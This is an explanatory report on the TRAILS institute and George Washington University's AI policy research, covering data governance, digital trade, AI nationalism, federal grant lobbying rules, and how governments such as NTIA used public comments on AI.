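# TRAILS and George Washington University in AI policy: data governance, digital trade and public consultation

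## What TRAILS is and what George Washington University does in it

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a research partnership of four US universities: the University of Maryland, George Washington University (GW), Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its researchers study what makes people trust artificial intelligence, how engineers can build systems that deserve that trust, and which public policies help sustain it. Two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fund the work. GW, in Washington, DC, supplies much of the institute's expertise on law and government.

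NSF announced the institute and its $20 million award on May 4, 2023. It was one of seven new AI institutes with a combined cost of $140 million, according to TRAILS's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023). According to BestColleges' *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI’s Trustworthiness*, the Maryland computer scientist Hal Daumé III was undecided about applying when David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at GW, suggested a joint bid with Morgan State. They chose participation in AI as their theme and had an interview lasting several hours before NSF made the award. Daumé became the institute's director.

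TRAILS set out to make people's trust in AI systems match the systems' actual trustworthiness, which can mean lowering trust as well as raising it. Broniatowski gives the example of a system whose training data reflect the biases of the people who designed it or labeled the data. Users unaware of those biases may take the output for objective and trust the system more than it deserves.

The institute's larger ambition is to move AI practice from "tech first" to "people first", a phrase that GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026) takes from its vision statement. In practice this means giving ethics, human rights and the views of affected communities more weight in how developers build and release AI. As a target it is hard to measure. The four strategic goals on TRAILS's *Research* page are somewhat more concrete:

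1. Find out what is needed, by developing and studying ways for people to take part in the design and the governance of AI.
2. Reduce barriers, through ethical and risk management practices, frameworks and policies.
3. Build tools, meaning methods and measures for assessing AI systems and making them more trustworthy.
4. Study AI in context, with technical tools for settings where people and systems keep influencing each other.

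The first goal mentions governance by name, and the second refers to it as "policies". The other two are mainly technical, although a regulator would need measures like those proposed in the third goal before it could enforce much. NIST staff also work with the institute on benchmarks, test beds and certification methods.

### GW's share of the work

TRAILS divides its research among four groups, which it calls "trails". Maryland professors lead the groups on participatory design and on methods and metrics. GW professors lead the other two, on sense-making and participatory governance. Morgan State focuses on community projects about AI and education, and Cornell contributes expertise in psychology, risk and law. TRAILS reports that a few private organizations also take part, including the company Arthur AI and the research group FinRegLab.

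GW and TRAILS both describe GW as a co-leader of the institute. In its announcement, NIST called the institute "led by the University of Maryland". The two descriptions are compatible because Maryland is the formal recipient of the NSF award, while GW helps direct the research.

Broniatowski is the institute's deputy director and its lead at GW. He also runs the sense-making group, which examines how people interpret AI systems and whether their trust matches how reliable and fair the systems are. His background is in decision-making under risk. He and Valerie Reyna of Cornell are using reports of AI failures to study why people react differently to the same incident. Their project, which TRAILS chose for funding in 2026, also examines whether explanations fitted to different worldviews restore trust better than technical detail. He is also a principal researcher at GW's Institute for Data,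 Democracy, and Politics, according to Tech Policy Press' *David A. Broniatowski*.

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs, leads the participatory governance group. She is a co-principal investigator on the award and works on data and AI governance. Her group studies how policymakers can foster trust in AI and encourage the public to take part in decisions about it. "There is no trust without participation and no accountability without participation," she said when the institute began. Her research covers the rules for data used in AI models, cross-border trade in data, and governments' efforts to consult the public.

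Aaronson's work is easy to misattribute because she holds several posts at once. Inter-American Dialogue's *Susan Ariel Aaronson* lists her current posts as co-principal investigator at TRAILS, director of GW's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, and senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI published most of the papers featured on her TRAILS profile, *Susan Ariel Aaronson*. Three of them date from 2022, before TRAILS existed, so they are not the institute's output, though they help to explain why it wanted her.

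The third GW figure, Zoe Szajnfarber, is a professor of engineering management and systems engineering. She spoke at the institute's 2026 conference, but the University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* lists only Aaronson and Broniatowski as investigators from outside Maryland. Until August 2026, Szajnfarber's main role was faculty director of Trustworthy AI at GW (GW TAI), a separate initiative. That month, she agreed to advise GW's president and provost on AI for an initial three-year term.

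### TRAILS, GW TAI and the Hub

GW TAI began on April 2, 2024, eleven months after TRAILS, and belongs to GW alone. Its first task was to help the university's researchers find each other. In The GW Hatchet's *Officials launch artificial intelligence research initiative* (2024), Szajnfarber explained that AI research at GW had spread across so many schools that faculty struggled to keep up with it or identify collaborators. TRAILS was one of the existing programs that the initiative was meant to connect.

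The two are also funded differently. TRAILS depends on a federal award, whereas GW TAI is a university initiative that also recruits corporate partners, the first of which was SAIC, a large technology contractor. In return, SAIC gets early access to research, a place in strategic discussions and contact with students, according to George Washington University's *Leading the Way to AI You Can Trust* (2024), which gives no sum. In the same announcement, the university promised that GW TAI would "assess and inform policy" with peer-reviewed evidence, so policy work from "trustworthy AI" researchers at GW could come from either body, and readers may need to check which.

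George Washington University's *Announcing the Next Phase of AI at GW* (2026) describes plans to turn the initiative into a university-level institute and search nationally for a permanent director. The GW Trustworthy AI Initiative reports that Ioannis Koutroulis, a physician and associate dean, has been interim director since September 1.

The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub is the oldest of the three. Aaronson co-founded it in 2019, four years before TRAILS, and still directs it. It has a narrower focus, covering data governance (the rules for collecting, using, sharing and protecting data) and digital trade (cross-border trade in data and online services). It does research and offers training and public events for people who need to understand those rules. Its home page lists two staff members, Aaronson and a research associate, and lists no funder.

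### Size and money in 2026

GW Today reported that by March 2026 more than 100 researchers were taking part in TRAILS, and that those at GW came from all ten of its schools. A month later, in GW Today's *GW Announces Transformation of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Szajnfarber gave the same number for GW TAI, which includes no other university. The memberships overlap, and one group's count may have been used for the other.

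NSF award 2229885, which funds TRAILS, still has its original five-year term, from June 1, 2023 to May 31, 2028. The most recent public figures are in HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards. By September 2025, before the award was half over, the government had obligated (legally committed) $17,190,049, up from $2.25 million at the start and about 86 percent of the planned $20 million. The recipient may not have spent all of it yet.

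In August 2026 TRAILS awarded its fourth round of seed grants, giving five research teams between $40,000 and $160,000 each, just over $515,000 in total. Broniatowski said the projects should "grow beyond TRAILS" through new partners and outside money. In the project closest to policy, GW's Joseph Dunne will work with Katie Shilton and Jwan Khisro of the University of Maryland to study how local governments in Maryland and Washington, DC, turn broad AI principles into everyday practice. They will also write guidance for other cities and counties.

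### How a university institute reaches policymakers

TRAILS planned from the beginning to have contact with government. Its award abstract lists congressional staff among the communities whose participation the institute aims to increase. But "working with policymakers" can describe very different activities, which leave different kinds of evidence.

| Route | Who starts it | What goes on record | Whose view it carries |
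|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | The researcher | The paper | The authors' |
| Convening, such as a conference | The institute, which invites officials | A program, sometimes a summary or recording | Each speaker's own |
| Informal briefing | Either side | Usually nothing public | The person giving the briefing |
| Formal testimony | A legislative committee | A written statement and often a transcript | The witness's, or an organization's if the witness speaks for it |
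| Written comment | An agency, which asks everyone at once | The comment, usually in a public file | Whoever signs it |
| Lobbying | The advocate | Disclosure reports, above certain legal thresholds | The client or employer |

A written comment usually responds to a request for comment, a notice in which an agency asks the public questions. Anyone can reply, so an invitation to testify is better evidence that someone in government wanted a researcher's views. Informal briefings may well matter more than either, but outsiders often learn of them only from the people who gave them.

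NSF's award terms require researchers to acknowledge its support. Outside scholarly journals, they must generally also state that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect NSF's. The 2023 announcement of TRAILS ends with a short version of this disclaimer and the award number. A policy recommendation in a TRAILS-funded paper therefore does not mean that NSF agrees with it. The standard wording does not mention the institute or the universities, so it does not show whether the authors' colleagues share their view.

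### What federal grant money may pay for

Section 200.450 of the federal grant rules, as reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), bars universities from charging certain lobbying costs to a federal award, but it does not stop them from lobbying with other money. The barred costs include attempts to influence the introduction of federal or state legislation, contacts with legislators or their staff to get a pending bill passed or changed, and campaigns that urge the public to do the same. They also include attending a hearing or analyzing a bill when this is done knowingly to prepare for such lobbying. The rule applies to subrecipients too, the partners that receive part of an award through its main holder.

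Most of a policy researcher's ordinary work remains allowable. The exceptions cover nonpartisan analysis and research reports, discussion of broad social and economic problems, and technical advice that a legislator has requested. Researchers may also give factual presentations on topics directly related to their award, through testimony or letters, in response to a documented request. Travel for that purpose is allowable only if the committee's chair or senior minority member has invited them in writing to a scheduled hearing. This condition matters less to GW, which is in Washington, than to Cornell, in upstate New York.

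Whether the grant covers a researcher's time can therefore depend on who made the request. If a Senate aide requests technical advice on a bill, the grant may cover it. If the researcher calls the aide unprompted to press for an amendment, it may not. Published opinion is harder to classify. In June 2023 Aaronson argued in *Barron's* that Congress should pass a national data protection law. The tax rules behind these exceptions allow nonpartisan analysis to include a conclusion, provided it presents the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. Whether a short magazine article meets that standard is debatable, but this matters only if the writer charges the time to a federal award.

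The rule is less strict about dealings with agencies. It bars only "improper" influence on executive branch officials over awards and regulations, defined as influence on any basis other than merit. A reasoned reply to an agency's request for comment falls well outside that definition. Universities also don't have to keep special time logs for employees who spend no more than a quarter of their hours lobbying in a given month, as long as the institution has not materially misstated its costs in the previous five years.

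These terms may soon change. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, proposed a rewrite of the grant rules. According to the American Council on Education's summary, *Office of Management and Budget Government-Wide Regulations for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the new text would forbid using award money to promote policy positions unrelated to the award's purpose. TRAILS could reasonably argue that its policy work is related, since AI governance is one of the four research areas in its award. Other provisions look more difficult for an institute that works through papers and meetings. Grants could pay for attending conferences only with the agency's express approval, and for publication only where a statute requires it. Agencies could also end awards at their own discretion.

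Congress has barred OMB from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026. Knott (2026) reported in November, in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, that universities and their allies feared agencies would bring in parts of it anyway. NSF, the agency that matters most to TRAILS, has instead removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal from its draft guidance, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule.

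## Governing AI through data and trade rules

Governments can regulate AI partly by regulating the data behind it, as Aaronson argued in *Data Dysphoria* (2023), a working paper. She developed the case in *Data Disquiet* (2024), a CIGI paper that the TRAILS award partly funded. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Large language models depend on data. They learn from huge quantities of text which words tend to follow which, so gaps and errors in the text can resurface in their answers.
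2. The data come through a supply chain that crosses firms and borders. Authors, websites, data brokers and developers each control a part of it, and few of them can see the rest.
3. Present law covers that chain only in pieces. Copyright law deals with creative works and privacy law with personal data, but the mixture that trains a model belongs to neither.
4. Lawmakers should therefore govern the data as well as the model. They should also start from an objective, namely datasets that are accurate, complete, representative and open to inspection, instead of writing separate rules for each type of data.

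Aaronson attributes chatbots' false statements largely to poor datasets, though her definition of these "hallucinations" also allows for wrong assumptions in the model as a cause. Better data would remove only some of these errors, because even a model trained only on true sentences can produce a likely continuation that is false.

Her evidence on the supply chain is stronger, particularly on how little outsiders can learn about it. In 2018 OpenAI named the collection of about 7,000 unpublished books it had used to train an early model. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Meta disclosed that 67 percent of the data for its first Llama model came from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, but gave only a general description of the data for Llama 2.

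The claim that law is piecemeal rests on narrower evidence. Aaronson examined only governments that had already acted on scraping or generative AI, and she says they are not a representative sample. In her paper, China comes closest to a coordinated approach. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services cover lawful sourcing, intellectual property, consent and data quality together, although some analysts she cites thought them vague or impractical.

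### One web page, four gaps

An invented example shows where Aaronson thinks the law falls short. A woman in Toronto posts about her thyroid treatment on a free patients' forum. She gives her name and her dose, pastes in two paragraphs from a newspaper, and gets a detail wrong. Another member corrects it a week later, but a bot has already copied the uncorrected page for a developer in California.

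The patient holds the copyright to the post, and the newspaper to the two paragraphs, but whether the developer may copy them depends on the country. Singapore allows copying for computational analysis, even by businesses, and Japan also has a broad exception. In the US, courts decide case by case under fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Aaronson blames much of the problem on developers who don't record where their data came from or check that they have the right to use them.

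The page also contains personal data, some of it medical. Most data protection laws require consent or another legal ground for using such data. The patient agreed to tell other patients about her dose, but not to help train a chatbot. The developer has no relationship with her and would struggle to find her, and it would be very hard for her to prove that a model had used her words. Regulators have occasionally intervened. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT and demanded age checks and a new legal basis for processing local users' data. It lifted the ban after OpenAI announced privacy controls.

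The forum has no paywall. Its terms of service may forbid scraping, but scrapers often ignore such terms. The owner can also use a small file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay away. In a 2023 count that Aaronson cites, 306 of the 1,000 top websites blocked OpenAI's crawler and only 28 blocked Anthropic's. Blocking does not affect pages already copied. Some sites have started charging for access instead. When Reddit did so in June 2023, the unpaid moderators of thousands of its forums protested. If the patients' forum did the same, its owner might get paid while the woman who wrote the post and the member who corrected it got nothing. Aaronson found no country that had decided whether developers should compensate such sites or their contributors. She worries that people will eventually stop contributing.

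Finally, Aaronson found no clear, universal rule requiring anyone to check the dataset, which now contains the patient's mistake, or to ask whom it leaves out. About a third of the world's population had never used the internet in 2022, so a scrape of the web contains little that those people wrote. A "data sheet", which records a dataset's origin, contents and intended uses, would at least let later users see that the page came from a patients' forum on a particular day. NIST recommends such documentation, but companies don't have to follow the advice. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires information about the data behind high-risk systems and a summary of the copyrighted material used to train foundation models, as Aaronson notes in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025).

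These remedies can conflict. If the patient refuses consent and the newspaper wants a fee, the developer may drop the page, which makes the dataset more lawful but less complete. Aaronson recognizes in her trade research that privacy rules can hinder data collection. But *Data Disquiet* does not specify which objective should take priority in a conflict, which a regulator working "by objective" would need to know.

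### Her proposals to Congress

In the June 2023 *Barron's* article, which TRAILS republished as *How to Regulate AI?*, Aaronson made three requests to Congress. None had become law as of 2025, and none is known to have been enacted in 2026.

She wanted a national personal data protection law that would define individuals' rights, companies' duties and the body responsible for enforcement. In her 2025 article, she wrote that the United States still lacked one. The government had adopted narrower measures aimed at foreign adversaries, including a Justice Department rule restricting transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive data to countries such as China and Russia.

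She also wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, to write rules on the data behind AI. She argued that bad data can hurt a company's value, so investors are entitled to know about it. The SEC already required disclosures about cyber threats. *Data Disquiet* added quarterly reports and outside audits to the plan, but conceded that its main weakness was that corporate governance rules would not cover privately held companies or government developers. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in Congress in December 2023, would instead have had the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure standards. Aaronson wrote that by 2025, American efforts on data provenance had not gone beyond guidelines.

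She also asked Congress to re-examine the legality of web scraping and to consider licensing the AI companies that do it. She relied on a *Washington Post* analysis of C4, a Google dataset drawn from 15 million websites, in which the copyright symbol appeared about 200 million times. That number is a poor measure of copyrighted works, since one page can contain several symbols and most protected writing has none. In early 2024, no federal law explicitly addressed scraping to build datasets. Authors and *The New York Times* had sued AI developers, leaving judges to decide what fair use allows.

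Aaronson has become blunter about AI politics. In an interview with Errichiello in *The Mixed Political Economy of AI*, she criticized the Trump administration and Congress for being unwilling to regulate AI's data, business models, companies or technology.

### What data rules can miss

Even if Congress had passed everything she asked for, a model trained on licensed, accurate and fully documented text could still help someone write malware. A chemistry textbook is an excellent source by every standard in *Data Disquiet*, but some of its content is dangerous. Other harms depend on how people use a system or what they connect it to, which may be hard to learn from the training data.

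The EU's AI Act approaches this problem by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once the computation used to train it passes a threshold, because computation is a rough guide to capability. Aaronson quotes the passage at length but is mainly interested in the documentation duties that follow.

Regulators could use data rules to limit some dangerous capabilities by keeping particular material, such as detailed methods for making a pathogen more dangerous, out of training sets. But this would make datasets deliberately incomplete, which is hard to reconcile with her goal of completeness.

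Aaronson's claims vary in strength. Her *Barron's* article calls data governance "clearly an effective way to regulate AI", pointing out that the EU and more than 30 other countries give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions without explicit consent. The existence of this right does not show that it works, and it governs how organizations use an AI system, regardless of the data used to train it. *The Data Governance Gaps*, her slides for the National Academies, makes the more careful claim that data governance is an effective route if policymakers can address the gaps. Her argument holds up well as a case for adding data rules to model rules, but replacing model rules with data rules would leave too much out.

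### National strategies and shared data

Before chatbots made training data a public issue, Aaronson studied what governments wanted from data. *A Future Built on Data* (2022) examined 51 nations and the European Union. According to the abstract that TRAILS reproduces, ten governments had published national data strategies. All were high-income except China, and two were authoritarian. Every strategy aimed to expand the supply of data and to build skills and infrastructure. Six sought an advantage in data-driven industries, and seven aimed to build trust. The study also found that data governance correlated with income, democracy and digital skill, but it did not establish which of these drives the others. Aaronson thought it was too early to judge whether the strategies worked.

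Very few of the policymakers saw data as a public good, and she thinks this is a serious mistake. Many people can use the same data without using it up, so records collected in one country could help researchers elsewhere study disease or climate change. But governments tend to guard data as an economic asset, and companies doubt they would gain from sharing it.

As a remedy, she proposed in another 2022 paper a new international body called the Wicked Problems Agency. "Wicked" problems are those that no one knows how to solve without creating further problems. The agency would create demand, and a market, for data that could help with them. It would also appeal to the conscience of those who hold the data, because "guilt is a great motivator", she writes. Guilt may work, but a company that considers its data a competitive advantage has a commercial reason to withhold it anyway. The idea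 looks more promising for data with little commercial value, or where a government is willing to pay.

### Digital trade and the American reversal of 2023

The patient's post crossed a border between Toronto and California, so trade rules may apply to it too. Digital trade agreements limit what governments can do to foreign data and software. Under data-flow rules, governments commit to letting information move between countries for business. Bans on data localization stop them from requiring companies to store or process data locally, and source-code protections stop them from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of doing business.

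Trade agreements with data-flow rules usually contain exceptions for aims such as privacy and national security. If Canada banned exports of medical data, a trading partner could challenge the ban under a data-flow rule, and Canada would invoke the privacy exception. Aaronson points out that neither the rule nor the exception would determine whether scraping a web page was legal.

According to Aaronson's *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (2024), the United States had promoted shared rules on data flows since 1997. It wrote strong versions into its 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada, the USMCA, and sought similar ones in electronic commerce talks among about 90 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). On October 25, 2023, it dropped its support for the WTO provisions on data flows and source code, as Patrick Leblond recounts in *After USTR’s move, global governance of digital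 trade is fraught with unknowns*. Leblond, a specialist in economic governance at the University of Ottawa and a CIGI fellow, has written with Aaronson on data and trade.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) explained that the country needed "policy space". Congress and regulators were still debating how to control large technology companies, and a binding trade commitment might rule out some of their options. For instance, a future law might require developers of AI hiring systems to show inspectors their code, and a foreign company could object that this broke a promise to protect source code. ITIF's *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023) quotes Katherine Tai, then the Trade Representative, as saying that getting ahead of the domestic debate would be "massive malpractice". GZERO Media reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the change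 as a defeat for lobbyists who wanted trade deals to thwart regulation. Some labor groups had long opposed the American push for free data flows, fearing that workers would be harmed by whatever other countries asked for in return.

Critics replied that the policy space already existed. AEI, a free-market think tank, noted that the USMCA's digital rules contain clear exceptions for legitimate public policy. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, argued before the trade subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee that strong digital trade rules do not preclude domestic regulation. In the same testimony, it urged the government to open a trade investigation into the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms. An investigation under American law is different from a WTO obligation, but anyone who feared that trade policy would be used against technology regulation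 could have cited that recommendation as evidence.

Much therefore depends on how far a legislature can rely on the exceptions in trade rules. A government that bans a product may have to show that the ban was necessary for a recognized purpose, and it cannot be sure beforehand that a panel will agree. This risk seems small for a privacy law, since privacy is a standard exception, but it is greater for new kinds of AI regulation that no panel has considered.

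The process also drew complaints. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* found no indication that USTR had consulted other agencies with authority over trade, except perhaps the Justice Department. The Stimson Center's *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn’t* attributed the decision largely to President Biden's belief that corporate concentration and the digital revolution were driving inequality and weakening democracies.

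Aaronson sided with the critics. Her December 2023 *Fortune* article, republished by TRAILS, warned that the reversal might damage American credibility in negotiations and made little sense for a country with such a strong position in digital markets. She later argued that AI developers constantly need new data from many countries, and that everyone would be better off if they obtained it under transparent, globally negotiated rules. Her *Data Disquiet* concedes that the WTO may not be the best place to discuss generative AI, although no other international organization has a rules-based system covering data.

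In July 2024 the negotiators settled on a text that included language on personal data but no binding commitment on data flows and nothing about AI. The American withdrawal only partly explains this outcome, because China was not pressing for an agreement either. By 2025 the United States had done little with its policy space and still had no general privacy law. That weakens USTR's case in hindsight, though a slow Congress is also a reason to avoid commitments that might constrain it later.

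### AI nationalism, protectionism and overcapacity

Aaronson's recent research has shifted from rules about data to governments' efforts to build their own AI industries. It extends an earlier interest in digital protectionism, which Aaronson (2018) warned may be self-defeating.

She defines protectionism as government intervention to ensure that domestic producers dominate the domestic market, using tools such as tariffs, quotas and subsidies. AI protectionism is the same practice applied to AI. AI nationalism is her broader term for policies that favor a country's AI firms over those of other countries. She prefers it to "AI sovereignty", a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI, because the policies she studies serve the nation first. Such policies can make it harder for firms elsewhere to develop AI at all, according to the summary of her 2024 paper on the subject in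 George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet on AI Nationalism*. She uses an older economic label, "beggar thy neighbour", for cases where one country gains at another's expense.

Her 2025 article sorts policies by whether they shut foreigners out. The EU has reserved time on some of its supercomputers for European startups, and 17 Chinese city governments have pledged computing vouchers for AI companies. She thinks such programs may distort trade if they exclude foreigners, even where that is not their purpose. Her most extreme example is the United States, which has restricted China's access to advanced chips, to capital and to Americans' personal data. She can think of no other country that has denied a rival so many components of a single product.

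Aaronson acknowledges that the evidence that this backfires is mixed. Studies disagree about how foreign competition affects innovation, although a World Bank study found that American export controls had reduced innovation in both countries. She also asserts, without citing evidence, that the United States needs Chinese data to build world-class AI. The "beggar thy neighbour" label doesn't settle the security question. If the aim is to slow a rival's military technology, harm to the rival's AI industry is intended, and the dispute is over whether the policy works and what drawbacks it has. Aaronson doubts that it works and compares export controls to a game of whack-a-mole.

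AI overcapacity is the most speculative of her ideas. Aaronson (2024) defines it in *AI could become the 'new steel' as overcapacity risk goes unnoticed* as a supply of AI that exceeds demand. Governments kept supporting steel after the world had too much of it, because each considered domestic production essential. More than 60 countries were spending public money on AI by 2023, and she feared that they would keep supporting it despite a surplus. Countries might then dump surplus AI abroad, where criminals could get it more easily, and developers might drop safeguards to attract investment. Governments could also hoard data, and other technologies might lose funding.

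The comparison with steel is limited because copying a finished model costs almost nothing, whereas each additional ton of steel requires ore and energy. A very low price is therefore weaker evidence of dumping for AI models. Overcapacity is easier to picture in data centers and chips. The article also adds up investment without estimating demand, so it describes a risk without showing that a surplus exists. In her résumé, Aaronson (2025) lists AI overcapacity among her current research topics.

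Aaronson's 2026 work with Michael Moreno, a research associate at GW, concerns a related danger, a surplus of manufactured goods. George Washington University's *Chatbots and AI-Enabled Manufacturing* (2026) announced their article on AI in factories, which TRAILS republished as *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made*. AI should help a single factory match its output to demand. But Aaronson and Moreno argue that if many countries subsidize expensive automated factories, the owners may have to keep producing to recover their investment, whether or not anyone wants the goods.

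## Do governments listen when they ask the public about AI?

Aaronson's other main subject at TRAILS is how governments consult the public about AI. In several papers since 2023, she and her co-authors have concluded that officials collect comments but make little visible use of them. The evidence supports part of that criticism, though her best-known example is weaker than she suggests.

### How she grades a consultation

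Her grading scale comes from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run public consultations. The scale has five levels, each with a larger promise to the public than the last. The right-hand column gives an invented example of a city that is thinking of buying facial recognition cameras.

| Level | What officials promise | What the city might do |
|---|---|---|
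| Inform | To keep people informed | Post a page explaining the cameras |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how comments influenced the decision | Invite written comments, then publish a reply |
| Involve | To reflect people's concerns directly in the options | Hold workshops while staff are still drafting the options |
| Collaborate | To seek advice on solutions and use as much of it as possible | Write the camera policy with a panel of residents |
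| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | Hold a binding referendum |

IAP2 designed the spectrum to help officials choose a suitable level of public participation. Aaronson uses it more to grade governments, and treats those that stop at "consult" as having fallen short. Her reading is stricter, since few people would want the public to decide on every government purchase.

She combines the spectrum with five questions, which she and Adam Zable developed for *Missing Persons* (2023), a study of national AI strategies:

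1. When did the government consult people, and by what means?
2. What background material did it give them beforehand?
3. Did it try to reach people from many walks of life and give them a chance to respond?
4. Who took part?
5. Did it show that it had used the comments?

Aaronson and Zable looked at 68 countries and the European Union and found 43 AI strategies. Eighteen governments had engaged their citizens in some way while writing one, and 13 of those had issued an open call for comments. Only four showed that the comments had shaped the final text.

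The fifth question measures what a government documents, which may differ from what it does. If an official rewrites a paragraph after reading a comment but tells nobody, the government scores the same as if the official had never read it, so the count of four is a minimum. But people who commented can't see undocumented influence either, so the measure suits a study of public trust better than a study of who shapes policy.

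In *Building Trust in AI* (2023), Aaronson looked for another kind of feedback, governments' evaluations of their own AI programs. She found that governments had evaluated four of 814 programs. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies that tracks AI policy, replied that it was too early to evaluate them. That answer is reasonable for new programs but poor for any that had already run for several years.

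### NTIA's questions about open-weight models

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models, AI models whose learned numerical parameters anyone can download. Users can adapt such a model and run it on their own machines without sending data to the developer. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, took on the task.

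In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) applied the five questions to what followed. NTIA's request for comment ran from February 20 to March 27, 2024, and contained 52 questions, counting sub-questions. Most people answered one or two. Databricks, a data and AI company, was among the few to answer them all. Some individuals sent vague remarks, tweets or artwork.

After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments. Individuals wrote 241 of them, or 74 percent. Firms sent 30, research organizations 25, nonprofits 17, trade associations nine and others four. Eighty-one of the individuals stayed anonymous, though some gave a profession, such as artist or high school teacher. They made up a third of the individuals and wrote a quarter of all comments. Aaronson calls this share "extremely large" and says it makes the reasons behind people's views harder to understand. She compares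 it only with her own earlier research, in which most commenters had identified themselves.

The commenters also favored open models more than the general public did. Most supported them, often while listing risks. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, only 23 percent wanted developers to open-source powerful AI models, while 47 percent were opposed and the rest did not know. The poll's question mentioned biological weapons and propaganda as well as the benefits of wider access, and different wording might have narrowed the gap.

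Her evidence on outreach is thinner. She found two speeches at Washington think tanks in which Alan Davidson, then NTIA's head, promoted the consultation, the second only six days before the deadline. She found no sign of roundtables or of work with other groups, but she concedes that NTIA had no duty to list every contact and that she cannot say whether it made a significant effort. In her executive summary, she omits this caution and writes that the agency "did not make an extensive effort to get a diversity of responses."

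She tried to ask NTIA, writing in August 2024 to the contact person named in the notice, who was about to go on vacation and did not answer her later emails. In September she wrote to Davidson, who replied at once and arranged a discussion with his staff for October 4. Two days before the discussion, she asked to interview the staff about the consultation, and NTIA cancelled. The paper's title comes partly from this experience. NTIA treated her poorly, but this happened after it had published its report and is little evidence of how staff had handled the comments.

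### What NTIA did with the comments

The main criticism in *Talking to a Brick Wall* is that NTIA "barely referred" to the public's comments in its final report. The paper's executive summary makes the stronger claim that the report contained no details about the public response.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) states that the agency received 332 comments and describes its findings as "based in large part" on these and on two public events with experts. The main text refers to commenters when discussing subjects including disinformation, bias and whether the First Amendment protects the sharing of model weights. Most of the detail is in the endnotes. The first 199 cite comments roughly 105 times, from about 50 named commenters, often with page numbers and long quotations.

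Some of these notes show that NTIA engaged with the answers. One endnote lists replies to its question about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy said about a year and a half, the company Unlearn.AI said six months to a year, and Meta said it was impossible to estimate in general. Another quotes 17 commenters in favor of judging open models by their "marginal risk", the danger they add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. NTIA based its whole analysis on that idea.

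It is harder to tell whether NTIA got the idea from the comments. In his second speech, on March 21, Davidson named marginal risk as something the agency had "already learned", but several organizations had not yet filed their comments. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Most commenters would have welcomed this conclusion, but NTIA might have reached it without them.

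A narrower version of Aaronson's criticism still holds. NTIA did not summarize who had commented or how opinion was divided, or explain which comments had changed its recommendations. Its citations also support her worry about insiders. Individuals wrote three-quarters of the comments, but nearly all the commenters cited in the first 199 endnotes are organizations, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which hosted Davidson's first speech, is cited at least eight times. The few people cited by name are specialists, and none of the cited commenters is anonymous.

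The explanation may be innocent, since NTIA was looking for evidence on technical questions and a 20-page submission with references is easier to cite than a paragraph from an artist. But an agency that wants only expert evidence could say so in the notice.

### Did NTIA owe anyone a reply?

American law treats requests for public comment differently depending on whether an agency is proposing a binding rule. If it is, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires the agency to accept and consider comments, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court may strike down the rule.

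Biden's order told NTIA to seek views and then report to the president, which is different from making a rule. Neither the order nor the 1946 act required NTIA to answer each commenter, so it broke no legal duty by not answering most of them.

The IAP2 spectrum sets a higher standard than the law, because even its "consult" level includes a promise to report how public input influenced the decision. Aaronson credits NTIA with informing and consulting the public, but the agency only partly met IAP2's standard for consulting.

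### Three countries, one rating

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares the American case with consultations in Australia and Colombia. The TRAILS award partly funded the paper, the third of four planned on how policymakers and the public communicate about AI.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight models | Safe and responsible AI | A draft national AI roadmap |
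| Open for comment | Feb 20 to Mar 27, 2024 | June 1 to Aug 4, 2023 | Jan 29 to Feb 6, 2024 |
| Written comments | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published comments) | Academia (57.5%) |
| What the government published afterwards | A report citing many organizations' comments | A response linking measures to particular submissions | A final roadmap stating that comments had improved it |
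| Levels credited | Inform, consult, acknowledge | Inform, consult, acknowledge | Inform, consult, acknowledge |

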